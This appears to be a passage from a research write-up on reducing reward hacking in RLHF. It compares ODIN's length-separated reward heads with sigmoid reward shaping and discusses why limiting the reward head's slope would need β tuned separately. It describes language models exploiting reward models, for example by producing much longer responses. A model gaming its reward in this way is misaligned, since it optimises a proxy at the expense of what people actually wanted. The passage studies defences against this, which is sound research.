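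A limit on the reward head's slope would guarantee that responses with similar features receive similar rewards. Two existing techniques resemble such a limit but don't constrain the slope.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two linear heads on the same features. Training pushes one head to track the length of the response and the other to ignore it, and the language model then learns only from the second. Setting the second head's weights to zero would also remove any link with length, so the method uses weight normalisation to prevent this. Weight normalisation writes the weight vector as a norm times a direction. Gogianu and colleagues note that training can change the norm in the standard form, so the head's slope has no limit. Even if the norm were fixed, the features could grow, and the reward with them.

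*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead caps the size of the reward. Its method subtracts the reward of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 5 adds 0.49 to the final reward, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007, so the language model gains little from extreme scores. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, but the method does not limit the slope of the reward model itself.

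In their main test, they trained a model with two billion parameters and had another language model compare its responses with those from before the training. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 0.1% of the comparisons with ordinary rewards and 70.8% with the sigmoid. With ODIN's reward model, it won none, and its responses became about four times as long. In ODIN's own experiments, though, which used a different model and dataset, human raters preferred its responses to those from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Training the reward model with an added squared penalty also led to no wins, but such a penalty doesn't limit the slope.

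Neither *ODIN* nor Fu and colleagues report testing a limit on the reward head's slope. Such a test would need to separate the effect of the slope from that of the reward's overall scale. Training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which here measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Dividing every reward by ten leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but the optimal language model becomes the same one that multiplying β by ten would give. When Fu and colleagues raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, the language model earned lower rewards but won more comparisons. Shrinking the head's weights tenfold might have had the same benefit without making the reward model any harder to exploit. A fair test would therefore have to tune β separately for the constrained and unconstrained heads.
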